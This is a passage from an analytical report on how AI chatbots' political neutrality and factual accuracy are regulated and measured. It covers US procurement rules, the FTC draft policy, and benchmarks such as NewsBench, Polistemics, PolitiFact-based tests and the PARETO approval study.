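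Hall calls the guidance "a reasonable start" and argues that the government should set ground rules but not rule on individual AI answers. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, also supports the aims, but objects that vendors can evaluate themselves, that agencies need to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and that user reports go to the vendor. OMB separately requires agencies to set up their own processes for reporting violations, which partly answers the last objection.

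Hickok's most serious charge is about how the order is applied. A coalition that included Hickok's organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll. Hickok wrote that the administration was still expanding its use of Grok as of March 2026. If agencies overlook such answers while penalizing left-wing ones, they are applying the rule unequally, even if its wording is neutral. Showing this would require comparing how agencies treated similar faults in other models, which outsiders can't do while so little about the government's testing is public.

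### The procurement clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, spent 2026 turning the principles into contract terms. Companies objected that the term "unbiased AI principles" was too vague. One trade group told the agency that contractors who only resell or integrate models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

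GSA issued its clause in late September after removing most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. But the government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time. Some companies were relieved by the clause but still worried about how it would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The clause took effect on October 19, and formal rulemaking will follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

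The contractor's duties are now mostly about process, while the government keeps wide discretion over content. A model that mentions systemic racism in an answer about housing could pass or fail a test for "ideological content" depending on who writes the test.

### The FTC's draft on accuracy

The rules above apply to what the government buys. The Federal Trade Commission, which investigated NewsGuard, has proposed a policy that would cover products for the general public. Under the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers its model toward ideological goals without telling them. The FTC (2026) released the draft on a 2–0 vote in July and took comments until the end of the month. It does not seem to have adopted a final version by early December.

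In a proposed policy statement, the FTC argues that AI companies have led customers to expect the most accurate and useful answers their technology allows. A company that secretly pursues another goal breaks that expectation, the FTC says, even if a state law pushes it to do so. The FTC's main example is a Colorado law that makes AI companies liable for certain discriminatory outcomes. Honest mistakes mostly fall outside the policy, and a company can avoid trouble by disclosing its goals prominently, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains.

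Disclosure is a sensible process requirement because a reader who knows that a chatbot has a political mission can discount its answers. But to decide which companies have something to disclose, the FTC must judge what the undistorted answer would have been. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan asks where the standard for truth should come from, and points out that a model could be "accurate" in the sense that it faithfully reflects its training data, even if those data are skewed.

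The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects what it describes as the FTC's claim that correcting bias makes an AI system less accurate. Suppose a company trains a hiring tool on the decisions of managers who undervalued women. Correcting the tool would make it worse at predicting whom those managers would have hired, and possibly better at predicting who would do the job well. Whether the correction makes the tool less accurate depends on which of these the tool is meant to predict.

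The draft could also cover some attempts at balance. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC lists public pressure over politically sensitive answers among the possible motives for steering. A literal reading of that list might cover a company that quietly retrained its chatbot to satisfy the 2025 order, though the company could protect itself by telling users what it had done.

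Critics from different political camps make much the same objection to the FTC's AI policy proposal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*). The libertarian Cato Institute warns that the FTC would be deciding subjectively which views are truthful. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) calls the proposal unconstitutional and cites a Supreme Court opinion that leaves it to speakers and audiences, not the government, to judge whether private expression is balanced.

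The FTC has some support for its starting point. The International Center for Law & Economics agrees that AI providers generally fall under the FTC Act, although it warns against excessive federal or state regulation. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue. People can accept both points and still doubt that the FTC should decide which answers ideology has distorted.

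The table sorts the main demands in these documents by whether an official can apply them without judging the dispute itself.

| Demand | Where it appears | Process or content? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose system prompts, specifications or evaluations | Order; optional in the memorandum | Process |
| Offer features that cite sources | Optional in the memorandum | Process |
| Report results of paired political prompts | Optional in the memorandum | Process, once someone has chosen the topics |
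| Acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information conflicts | Order, memorandum, GSA clause | Both: an official must judge which information is reliable |
| Disclose ideological goals to consumers | FTC draft | Both: an official must judge which goals distort answers |
| Avoid "unsolicited ideological content" | Government tests under the GSA clause | Mostly content |
| Avoid favoring "dogmas such as DEI" | Order | Content |

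An agency that wanted to stay near the top of the table could require vendors to publish their paired prompts and all the answers. Conservatives and progressives could then check the topics and the grading themselves, and the agency would not have to rule on any answer.

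## Whether a good process predicts a correct answer

A high process score is evidence of a correct answer only if correct answers get high scores more often than wrong ones do. The bigger the difference, the stronger the evidence.

### An invented calculation

Suppose an evaluator collects 200 answers, half of them correct, and gives a high process score to 80 of the 100 correct answers and 40 of the 100 wrong ones. Of the 120 answers with high scores, 80 are correct. For a reader who knows nothing else about an answer, a high score therefore raises the chance that it is correct from 50% to about 67%.

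Reputable sources often support both sides of a contested topic, so a wrong answer can easily cite good pages and report them accurately. Suppose that 75 of the 100 wrong answers now score high, along with the same 80 correct ones. A high-scoring answer then has only a 52% chance of being correct (80 out of 155).

The table repeats the calculation for other rates, always starting from even odds and giving high scores to 80% of correct answers.

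| Wrong answers that score high | Chance that a high-scoring answer is correct | Chance that a low-scoring answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 57% | 33% |
| 75% | 52% | 44% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 47% | 67% |

The score is useless as a sign of accuracy at 80% and misleading at 90%. That could happen if the most respected sources on a topic share a mistake, because answers that follow them would be well sourced but wrong.

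The starting odds matter too. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a high score at the rates in the top row raises the chance that its answer is correct to only 95%.

### Carrying the rates over to contested questions

An evaluator can measure these rates only on settled questions and has to assume that they also hold for contested ones. Using good sourcing to identify the correct answers to contested questions would be circular.

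Goldman's eclipse example suggests a partial solution, which is to ask chatbots about things people dispute now but can check later. An evaluator could ask how much prices will rise after a new tariff, record the process scores, and check the answers a year later. By then the price rise will be known, but economists may still disagree about how much of it the tariff caused. Questions that events settle are probably easier than those that stay open, so results from them may overstate how often a good process leads to a correct answer.

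The evaluator can at least publish results for a range of rates, as in the table. Readers should know if a process score is informative only when wrong answers rarely score well.

### A test on same-day news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions with agreed answers. Over two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked them 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about details in BBC News articles published that day. Four of the models got more than 90% right. On a smaller set of questions, scores fell by 16 to 17 points when the models had to answer without options.

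Models that cited sources more often were not reliably more accurate. GPT-5, whose sources Jin and colleagues had rated highest in SourceBench, cited at least one page in 97.8% of its answers and got 85.0% right. Gemini 3 Pro cited a page in 84.7% and got 93.7% right. Across the six models, the rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, with a p-value of 0.54. But with only six models, a correlation has to be very strong to be statistically significant, so a real link is still possible.

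Citation rate is also a crude measure of process, because it doesn't show whether the cited page supports the claim. Onweller and colleagues found that models from the companies whose models cited most, such as OpenAI, had weaker support for their claims.

Changing a single model's process provides better evidence. When Suzgun's team turned off web search for the questions from the US and Canada, accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points, so access to current sources clearly matters for recent events.

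Most of the errors came from failed searches. In 38.8% of errors, the model found nothing relevant enough, and in another 32.7% it found a different source with different details. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language maritime reports gave 10–12%, and the answer used their figure. Such an answer, which Suzgun and colleagues call "smart wrong", can cite a real page, report it accurately and get full marks for citation support. The answer about sailors is wrong only if the BBC's figure is the right one, an assumption built into the benchmark.

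A model can also search diligently for evidence of something that didn't happen. The researchers altered a fact in some questions, for example by crediting the Heritage Foundation with a figure that came from another group. The accuracy of four models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. According to the researchers, models took the user's version of events as true and then looked for information that fit it.

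### NewsBench

Forum AI's NewsBench, released in May 2026, grades accuracy, neutrality and source quality separately, so it can be used to check whether they are correlated. The company collected 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to 3,136 prompts on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and consumer questions.

LLM judges did the grading, and Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* explains how the company builds them. Staff ask experts how they would assess a difficult political answer, turn their replies into criteria, and have the experts try the criteria on real answers. The judges then receive both the experts' marks and their reasoning. For NewsBench, a bipartisan group that included former cabinet officials, economists and journalists defined what a good answer was. The judges matched the group's consensus 86% of the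 time.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a factual error | 9% | 25% | 41% | 43% |
| Foreign-policy answers citing state-controlled media | 51% | Not given | Not given | 44% |
| Answers citing a commercial source | 56% | Not given | Not given | 74% |
| Direction of neutrality failures | 16 left for each 1 right | 5 left for each 1 right | 13 left for each 1 right | 4 right for each 1 left |

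Overall, about 30% of answers contained a factual error and almost a quarter failed on neutrality. The ratios in the last row show only the direction of the failures, so a chatbot with few failures could still have a lopsided ratio. Across the four chatbots, 35% of foreign-policy answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet, which implies an average of roughly 22% for Gemini and Claude.

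Claude had the best average score for source quality, but more than 40% of its answers contained an error. In one, it credited two quotes about Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed the quotes to Adelita Grijalva. ChatGPT made the fewest errors, although half of its foreign-policy answers cited state-controlled media.

Citing a state outlet can be appropriate, since an answer may need to report what a government claims, but some of the citations are hard to defend. Claude, for example, cited *Global Times*, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. Still, a chatbot can cite such outlets without repeating their falsehoods. When NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots with false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, the chatbots mostly debunked them (Huo 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots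 would handle foreign propaganda*).

#### What four chatbots can show

Claude's results show that good sources don't guarantee accurate answers, but not that good sources are useless. Four systems can be ranked in 24 different orders, so even a perfect match between the rankings for sources and accuracy would have a 1 in 24 chance of happening by luck.

A comparison between chatbots can also hide a pattern within each of them. In this invented example, the totals match the error rates of Claude and ChatGPT:

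| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are well sourced | 80% | 40% |
| Errors in well-sourced answers | 38% | 6% |
| Errors in poorly sourced answers | 53% | 11% |
| Errors in all answers | 41% | 9% |

In both chatbots, well-sourced answers have fewer errors, but the chatbot with better sources still makes far more errors, for some other reason. Readers therefore need to compare the error rates of well-sourced and poorly sourced answers within each chatbot. Forum AI could calculate these rates because it graded every answer on both accuracy and sources.

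Length might be one such reason. An answer counts as inaccurate if it contains at least one error, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with 25 claims has about a 40% chance.

The judges add more uncertainty because they disagree with the expert consensus 14% of the time. That is more than ChatGPT's 9% error rate, so the error rate depends heavily on which answers the judges and experts disagree on. These disagreements are less likely to explain a gap as large as the one between 9% and 41%, unless the judges react differently to the chatbots' styles.

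Other tests rank the chatbots differently. On the BBC questions, Grok 4 got 95.0% right and GPT-5 did worst of the five newer models. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), human experts scored answers from eight free chatbots on sensitive topics in 15 countries. Grok came first with an average of 4.59 out of 5, ahead of Gemini (4.35) and ChatGPT (4.10), though these scores also cover neutrality, balance and tone. The tests used different chatbot versions and questions, so they don't prove any of the rankings wrong, but they do make it risky to generalize from one table of four chatbots.

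#### Errors, lean and contested questions

Forum AI announced that answers about the midterm elections had a 90% chance of a material flaw, meaning at least one of a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a state-controlled outlet. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error. So at least 60% of the flawed answers failed only on lean or sources. Readers who take the 90% as the rate of factual errors will think the chatbots are much less accurate than they are.

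The factual errors in NewsBench concern settled details such as dates, numbers and attributions, even when the answers are about contested topics. For example, Gemini claimed that Arkansas health insurance premiums were rising by 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. That claim is wrong whatever anyone thinks of health policy. Such errors can't show how often well-sourced answers reach the right conclusion on a disputed question.

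The neutrality grades bear more directly on the disputed questions, but assigning them requires judging content. Grok speculated that differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" mostly explain why fewer women than men enter tech. NewsBench treats this as a violation of neutrality, which makes sense if the causes are an open question. Someone who thinks research has settled the question would instead call the claim accurate or inaccurate. The company acknowledges that where experts disagree, its judges capture the "central tendency" of their opinions, and it sends the hardest cases to a human panel.

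Forum AI also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells evaluation reports, custom benchmarks and LLM judges, according to the investment-data company Preqin, so a study that finds many faults in chatbots helps advertise those products. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that some of Forum AI's experts are paid and others own equity. Perplexity's venture fund is an investor, and Perplexity's chatbot was not among the four tested. None of this shows that the figures are wrong, but it is a good reason for another group to repeat the test.

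#### Good sources, badly reported

Claude used good sources but still made frequent errors, which suggests checking whether answers represent their sources faithfully. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 761,495 citations from ten models, using questions from the Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. An LLM judge decided whether each source was a suitable type for the question (a personal blog might be suitable for a cooking question but not for a medical one) and, separately, whether the answer represented the page faithfully.

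| | GPT-5 | Claude Haiku | All ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable source | 8.0% | 30.1% | 27.1% |
| Answer misrepresents the source | 42.3% | 12.3% | 30.6% |

GPT-5 chose suitable sources but often misreported them, while Claude Haiku chose less suitable sources but reported them more accurately. Averaging each model's two failure rates gives 25% for GPT-5 and 21% for Claude Haiku, which hides this difference. An evaluator therefore has to specify which part of the process they mean before asking whether it predicts accuracy. Seo and colleagues did not grade whether the answers were correct, so their data can't show which part predicts accuracy better.

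### Polistemics

*Polistemics* (Peters and colleagues, July 2026) grades each report of a party's position against the passage the model was given, so it needs no answer key about the world. The 485 passages come from explanations that 15 German and Dutch parties supplied to official voting guides.

The benchmark grades three qualities. Faithfulness means reporting the passage accurately and adding nothing to it. Impartiality means not praising, criticizing or softening the party's position. Calibration means expressing as much confidence as the passage supports. The table gives the average German scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash.

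| Condition | What the model receives | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A passage with a clear position | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Counterfactual | An opposing party's position under this party's name | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | A passage rewritten to hide the position | 85% |
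| Contradictory | Two passages with opposite positions | 80% |

The models were good at avoiding bias, averaging 98% on impartiality, but worse at recognizing weak evidence, averaging 85% on calibration. When the passage was vague, they often read a position into it. Scores were higher in the Dutch test, but the same conditions were the hardest.

Because the judges compare answers only with the evidence, their scores don't measure whether the answers are true. When there was no passage, GPT-5.4 always declined to give a position and got a perfect score. Claude and Qwen usually admitted that they had no evidence but then often answered from memory, and they scored 83% and 74%. The benchmark penalized these answers even though 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real position.

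There is a good case for the penalty, because parties change their positions after a model's training ends and a reader has no passage to check the answer against. But someone who only wanted to know where a party stood would have learned more from Claude than from GPT-5.4.

The counterfactual condition instead rewards false answers. For example, Germany's conservative CDU/CSU supports military aid to Ukraine, but the passage attributed to it might oppose that aid. A model would then pass by reporting that the CDU/CSU opposes the aid, and would risk failing if it corrected the passage from memory. This fairly tests whether a model follows the evidence it is given, but not whether its answer is true.

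A party's own explanation is an obvious choice of evidence for a question about its position, but for a question about the minimum wage, someone would have to pick the studies. A model that received only the four studies behind Answer A could get a perfect score and still mislead readers. When the evidence is fixed in advance, the person who chooses the passages has to judge the content instead of the person who grades the answer.

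To prepare the passages, a language model rewrote each party's explanation to a standard length, which more than doubled the density of intensifying words such as "massive" and "radical". The judges then checked whether answers softened the rewritten version, so an answer that toned it down may have been closer to what the party wrote. Peters and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much a passage grew and whether models passed this check, but they did not have people validate the judges' verdicts.

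### The PolitiFact study

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing the evidence improved models' answers. They gave 15 models 6,137 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Each model had to predict PolitiFact's rating or answer that it lacked enough information.

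Some models worked from memory and some could search the web. In another condition, models received the six most relevant summaries from a database of PolitiFact's articles. The scores below are F1 averaged over the six ratings, so each rating counts equally.

| Model | Memory only | Web search | PolitiFact summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
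| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The summaries raised scores by an average of 233% across all the models, far more than search did. Models designed to reason at length gained only about 0.06 without the summaries. Search helped OpenAI's models a lot but made Gemini slightly worse, probably because it had trouble finding useful pages. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers. Developers have since replaced these models, so the gaps between conditions are more informative than the scores.

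DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is access to the right information. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six summaries included the one for the claim in question 98% of the time, so a model could do well by copying the rating. Web search gave some models a similar advantage. GPT-4o, for example, linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The study shows that models can find and use a verdict when someone supplies it, but not that they would reach the same verdict from equally good evidence without one.

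Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible. When almost every source gets a good rating, the rating can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones. The same is true in the rows of the invented table where wrong answers score high about as often as correct ones.

The answer key is also open to dispute. Nobody needs a political opinion to reject the claim that every McDonald's french fry comes from potatoes grown on Bill Gates's farmland. It is harder to grade Mike Pence's claim that US abortion law was closer to China's and North Korea's than to Western Europe's. PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False", which means a claim contains some truth but ignores critical facts. A "Half True" claim leaves out important details or takes things out of context. To choose between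 the two ratings, a fact-checker has to decide which facts about abortion law are critical, and people on opposite sides of the debate may well disagree.

The sources the search models cited leaned left, even without PolitiFact. The researchers measured each site's lean by which party's supporters had shared it on Twitter. They leave open whether the lean reflects the models, their search tools or the range of sources available. A conservative who distrusts both PolitiFact and these sources could see a high score as agreement within one political camp.

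An evaluator could answer some of these objections by removing the verdicts from the summaries and keeping only claims that conservative and progressive fact-checkers rate the same way. This would be a fairer test of whether good evidence leads to correct answers. But it would also remove many of the contested claims, leaving mostly settled questions again.

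## Whether political opponents agree on the standards

Political opponents can agree on criteria in the abstract, on the quality of particular sources, or on actual answers, and an evaluator who finds one kind of agreement can't assume the others. For example, a conservative and a progressive might both want a chatbot to explain where its information comes from and approve of the same answer about gun control, but disagree about whether *The New York Times* is a good source. Nearly all the research on this question is American.

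### What people want from factual information

In July and August 2026, AP-NORC asked 1,036 US adults how important several factors are to them in deciding whether information is factual. USAFacts, a nonpartisan organization that publishes government data, funded the poll.

| Factor | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important | Closest standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| It explains how the information was gathered | 71% | 5% | Sourcing transparency |
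| It provides more than one viewpoint | 63% | 8% | Even-handedness |
| It does not include opinions | 56% | 15% | Fact-opinion separation |
| It includes information I agree with | 21% | 49% | None |

Most adults endorse criteria that resemble process standards, and few admit to judging information by whether they agree with it. Their answers have changed little over time. In 2019, AP-NORC found that 75% valued an explanation of how information was gathered, and in 2020 it found that 77% did.

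AP-NORC didn't publish results by party for this question, although it did for several others in the same poll. The closest substitute is AP-NORC's *State of the Facts* (2019), which reports that at least eight in ten Democrats and Republicans agreed that facts must be accurate, complete and transparent. The transparency figure is a little puzzling, because only 75% of all adults called transparency very or extremely important that year, so independents would have had to be much less likely to say so than supporters of either party. USAFacts' *State of the Facts Poll 2019* (2019) makes the safer claim that majorities of both parties consider transparency a key element of a fact.

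Criteria like these are also easy to agree with, because agreeing requires no concession. Someone can want answers to include more than one viewpoint in general and still object when an answer about abortion includes the opposing side's view.

Republicans and Democrats differ over equal coverage even as a general principle. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey, 87% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats said journalists should always strive to give every side equal coverage. Pew's *U.S. journalists differ from the public in their views of ‘bothsidesism’* reports that 55% of journalists thought every side does not always deserve equal coverage, compared with 22% of the public. So an evaluator who hires journalists to grade even-handedness will get raters whose view of it is unusual among supporters of both parties.

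Support for other journalistic values looks weaker at first. AP-NORC's *Most of the Public Doesn’t Fully Embrace Key Principles of Journalism* (2021) found that only 11% of Americans fully endorsed all five principles it tested: oversight of the powerful, transparency, factualism, social criticism, and giving a voice to the less powerful. MediaPost's *Study* reports that 67% supported factualism, but only 29% agreed that reporting on society's problems helps to improve it.

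The low totals depend partly on how the researchers counted. Nieman Lab (2021) points out that 74% of respondents agreed that it is important to "offer a voice to the voiceless" and only 4% disagreed, yet the study put support for that value at 50%. Similarly, 69% agreed with a statement about transparency, but the study put support at 44%. The 11% figure therefore doesn't mean the other 89% reject these values.

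The Media Insight Project's full report, *A new way of looking at trust in media*, concludes that unease with these values has more to do with people's moral instincts than with their politics. If so, a panel with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still leave out many people who are uncomfortable with the standards.

### Which sources people trust

Democrats and Republicans who both want facts to be well sourced often disagree about which sources are good. The 2019 poll found large gaps:

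| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the input of scientists | 72% | 40% |
| Trust the input of academics | 57% | 30% |
| Trust the input of the media | 23% | 11% |
| Trust public television or radio | 57% | 17% |
| Trust national TV news | 37% | 14% |

These gaps can also reverse. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency changed hands, the share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41% (AP-NORC, 2026). SourceBench's rule gives every government website top marks. That would have pleased most Democrats and few Republicans in 2024, and would now divide each party.

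Other researchers have found more agreement by asking about a wider range of outlets. In *Fighting Misinformation on Social Media Using Crowdsourced Judgments of News Source Quality* (2019), Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked nearly 2,000 Americans how much they trusted 60 news sites, some mainstream, some hyperpartisan and some that published fake news. Democrats and Republicans trusted the mainstream sites more than the others, although the difference was smaller for Republicans, mostly because they trusted mainstream sites less than Democrats did. When Pennycook and Rand gave the two parties equal weight, the public's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

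This shows that opponents can agree on which sites are junk. But as with the professional raters, a high correlation can hide disagreement about outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. The ratings also became much less accurate when the researchers excluded people who didn't know the site they were rating, so much of the crowd's apparent skill came from distrusting unfamiliar names. Such a system would underrate careful but little-known local newspapers.

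People might also rate sources differently if their ratings had consequences. Ziv Epstein, Pennycook and Rand tested this in *Will the Crowd Game the Algorithm?* (2020) by telling half of 984 participants that their answers would inform how social media ranks content. This made the ratings more polarized by party, but participants still trusted mainstream sites far more than the others, and their ratings still closely matched those of fact-checkers. An evaluator who plans to publish source ratings should probably expect a similar increase in partisanship.

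The same divide appears when people choose a fact-checker. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) let 293 Americans choose between two fact-checking chatbots they had built, after showing them examples of the news outlets each would use. One list included The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the other included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. The left-leaning list attracted 89% of liberals, 75% of moderates and 36% of conservatives, so conservatives chose the other side's outlets more often than liberals did.

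### Perceived slant

Political opponents agree more when they judge answers instead of sources. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from 24 models to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant.

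The Democrats' ratings are more informative than the Republicans'. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. This effect could explain why Republicans saw a left-leaning slant, but it would have led Democrats to see a right-leaning one.

One of the questions was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the country should abolish it, and mentioned neither victims' families nor the possibility of deterrence. Users saw this answer as left-leaning. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, users found the answers less biased and higher in quality, and were more likely to trust them.

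People can agree that an answer leans left without agreeing that it is wrong. Hall told Harrison that users may see an incorrect answer as neutral or a correct one as slanted. An accurate answer about which party's president added more to the national debt could seem slanted to supporters of both parties. Hall and the other researchers planned to test questions with clear factual answers next.

### Maximum equal approval

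Measuring slant doesn't show whether an answer is good. A refusal, for example, has no slant but may satisfy nobody. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that a neutral answer should get as much approval as possible from opposing sides, with equal approval from each. They call this maximum equal approval.

To find such an answer, an evaluator would:

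1. Ask people on each side of an issue how much they approve of several answers, and convert their replies to a score from 0 to 1.
2. Discard any answer if another one does at least as well with both sides and better with one of them. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier.
3. From those, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' scores.

Without the second step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

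Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American issues, such as abortion, deportation and school vouchers. For each issue, they took ten questions from Reddit that ranged from neutral to highly charged, and they collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five models each gave their ordinary, or default, answer. GPT-5.4 also wrote an argument for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended by acknowledging the trade-offs. Then 7,434 participants stated their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The dataset is called PARETO.

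The table shows each answer's average approval scores across all 20 issues and whether another answer in the table would eliminate it under the second step.

| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Eliminated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | No |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | Yes |
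| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | No |
| GPT-5.4, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | No |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | No |

The two sides' ratings were as close for Grok's default answers as for the balanced ones, but both sides liked the balanced ones more. Of the five types that remain, the balanced answers have by far the smallest gap in ratings. When Stray and colleagues applied the test to each issue separately, the balanced answers won on 60% of the issues, and no other type won on more than 15%.

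On every issue, at least one type of answer had an average approval score above 0.60 from both sides. That is encouraging, but the approval was lukewarm. A participant who neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response" counted as 0.5, and one who agreed counted as 0.75, so an average of 0.68 falls between those two responses.

People also approve of balanced answers somewhat less than answers that argue for their own side. The average drop was less than 10%, but it reached 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant rejected even-handedness itself on school vouchers, responding to a balanced answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

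#### Approval and truth

PARETO deliberately leaves out purely factual disputes. It covers whether people favor a carbon tax, for example, but not whether the climate is changing. Its results therefore can't show whether opponents would accept the same answer about the effects of voter ID laws or the origin of COVID-19.

An answer can also win approval by repeating a mistake that both sides share. If supporters and opponents of a tariff both believe it raised twice as much revenue as it did, both may approve of an answer that gives the wrong figure. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, and expect this to make answers more accurate. That seems plausible when one side knows the facts and has a reason to point them out, but the study didn't test it.

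Maximum equal approval also isn't clearly either kind of standard. An evaluator can apply it without choosing the correct conclusion, but it doesn't measure how the AI produced the answer. An answer with invented evidence would pass if readers on both sides liked it and nobody noticed the invention.

#### Do people apply separate criteria?

Participants also rated whether each answer was fair, was biased against their view, summarized the issue well, and included their view. These ratings all tended to rise and fall with approval. Stray and colleagues note that researchers studying news have found the same pattern, where ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness all seem to reflect a single underlying opinion.

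Participants on average rated a one-sided argument for their own position as slightly fairer than a balanced answer, by up to 2%. If they had judged fairness by whether an answer gave both sides a hearing, the balanced answer should have scored much higher. So when a conservative and a liberal both call an answer fair, they may mean little more than that they liked it.

Participants' comments suggest what they did notice. The researchers used language models to sort the comments, and the table shows how often people who liked an answer gave each reason.

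| Reason for liking the answer | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Balanced presentation | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Agrees with the user | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Separates facts from opinions | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Supports claims with evidence | 10% | 5% | 3% |

People clearly noticed balance, since they praised it far more often in the balanced answers than in the one-sided ones. They seldom mentioned evidence or the separation of fact from opinion. This may be partly because the answers were limited to about 150 words and the researchers hadn't asked the models to cite sources, so there was little sourcing to praise. The experiment can't show whether opponents agree about provenance, citations or dates.

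An evaluator who wants separate judgments will probably have to ask narrower questions. People are more likely to give their overall opinion of an answer when asked "Is this answer fair?" than when asked "Does the linked page contain this figure?" The evaluator could also have different people answer each question, so that a low opinion of an answer's politics doesn't affect the mark for its links.

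### Fact-checkers from the other side

Experiments by He and colleagues also tested whether people accept answers from political opponents. In the first, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, then checked four with a left-leaning chatbot and four with a right-leaning one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.1. The researchers told each to reflect its side's principles and colored its citations blue or red to show which way each source leaned. In the second experiment, participants chose which chatbot to use.

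| What the chatbot did | Average change in trust, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly called a true headline true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| Correctly called a false headline false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrongly called a true headline false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
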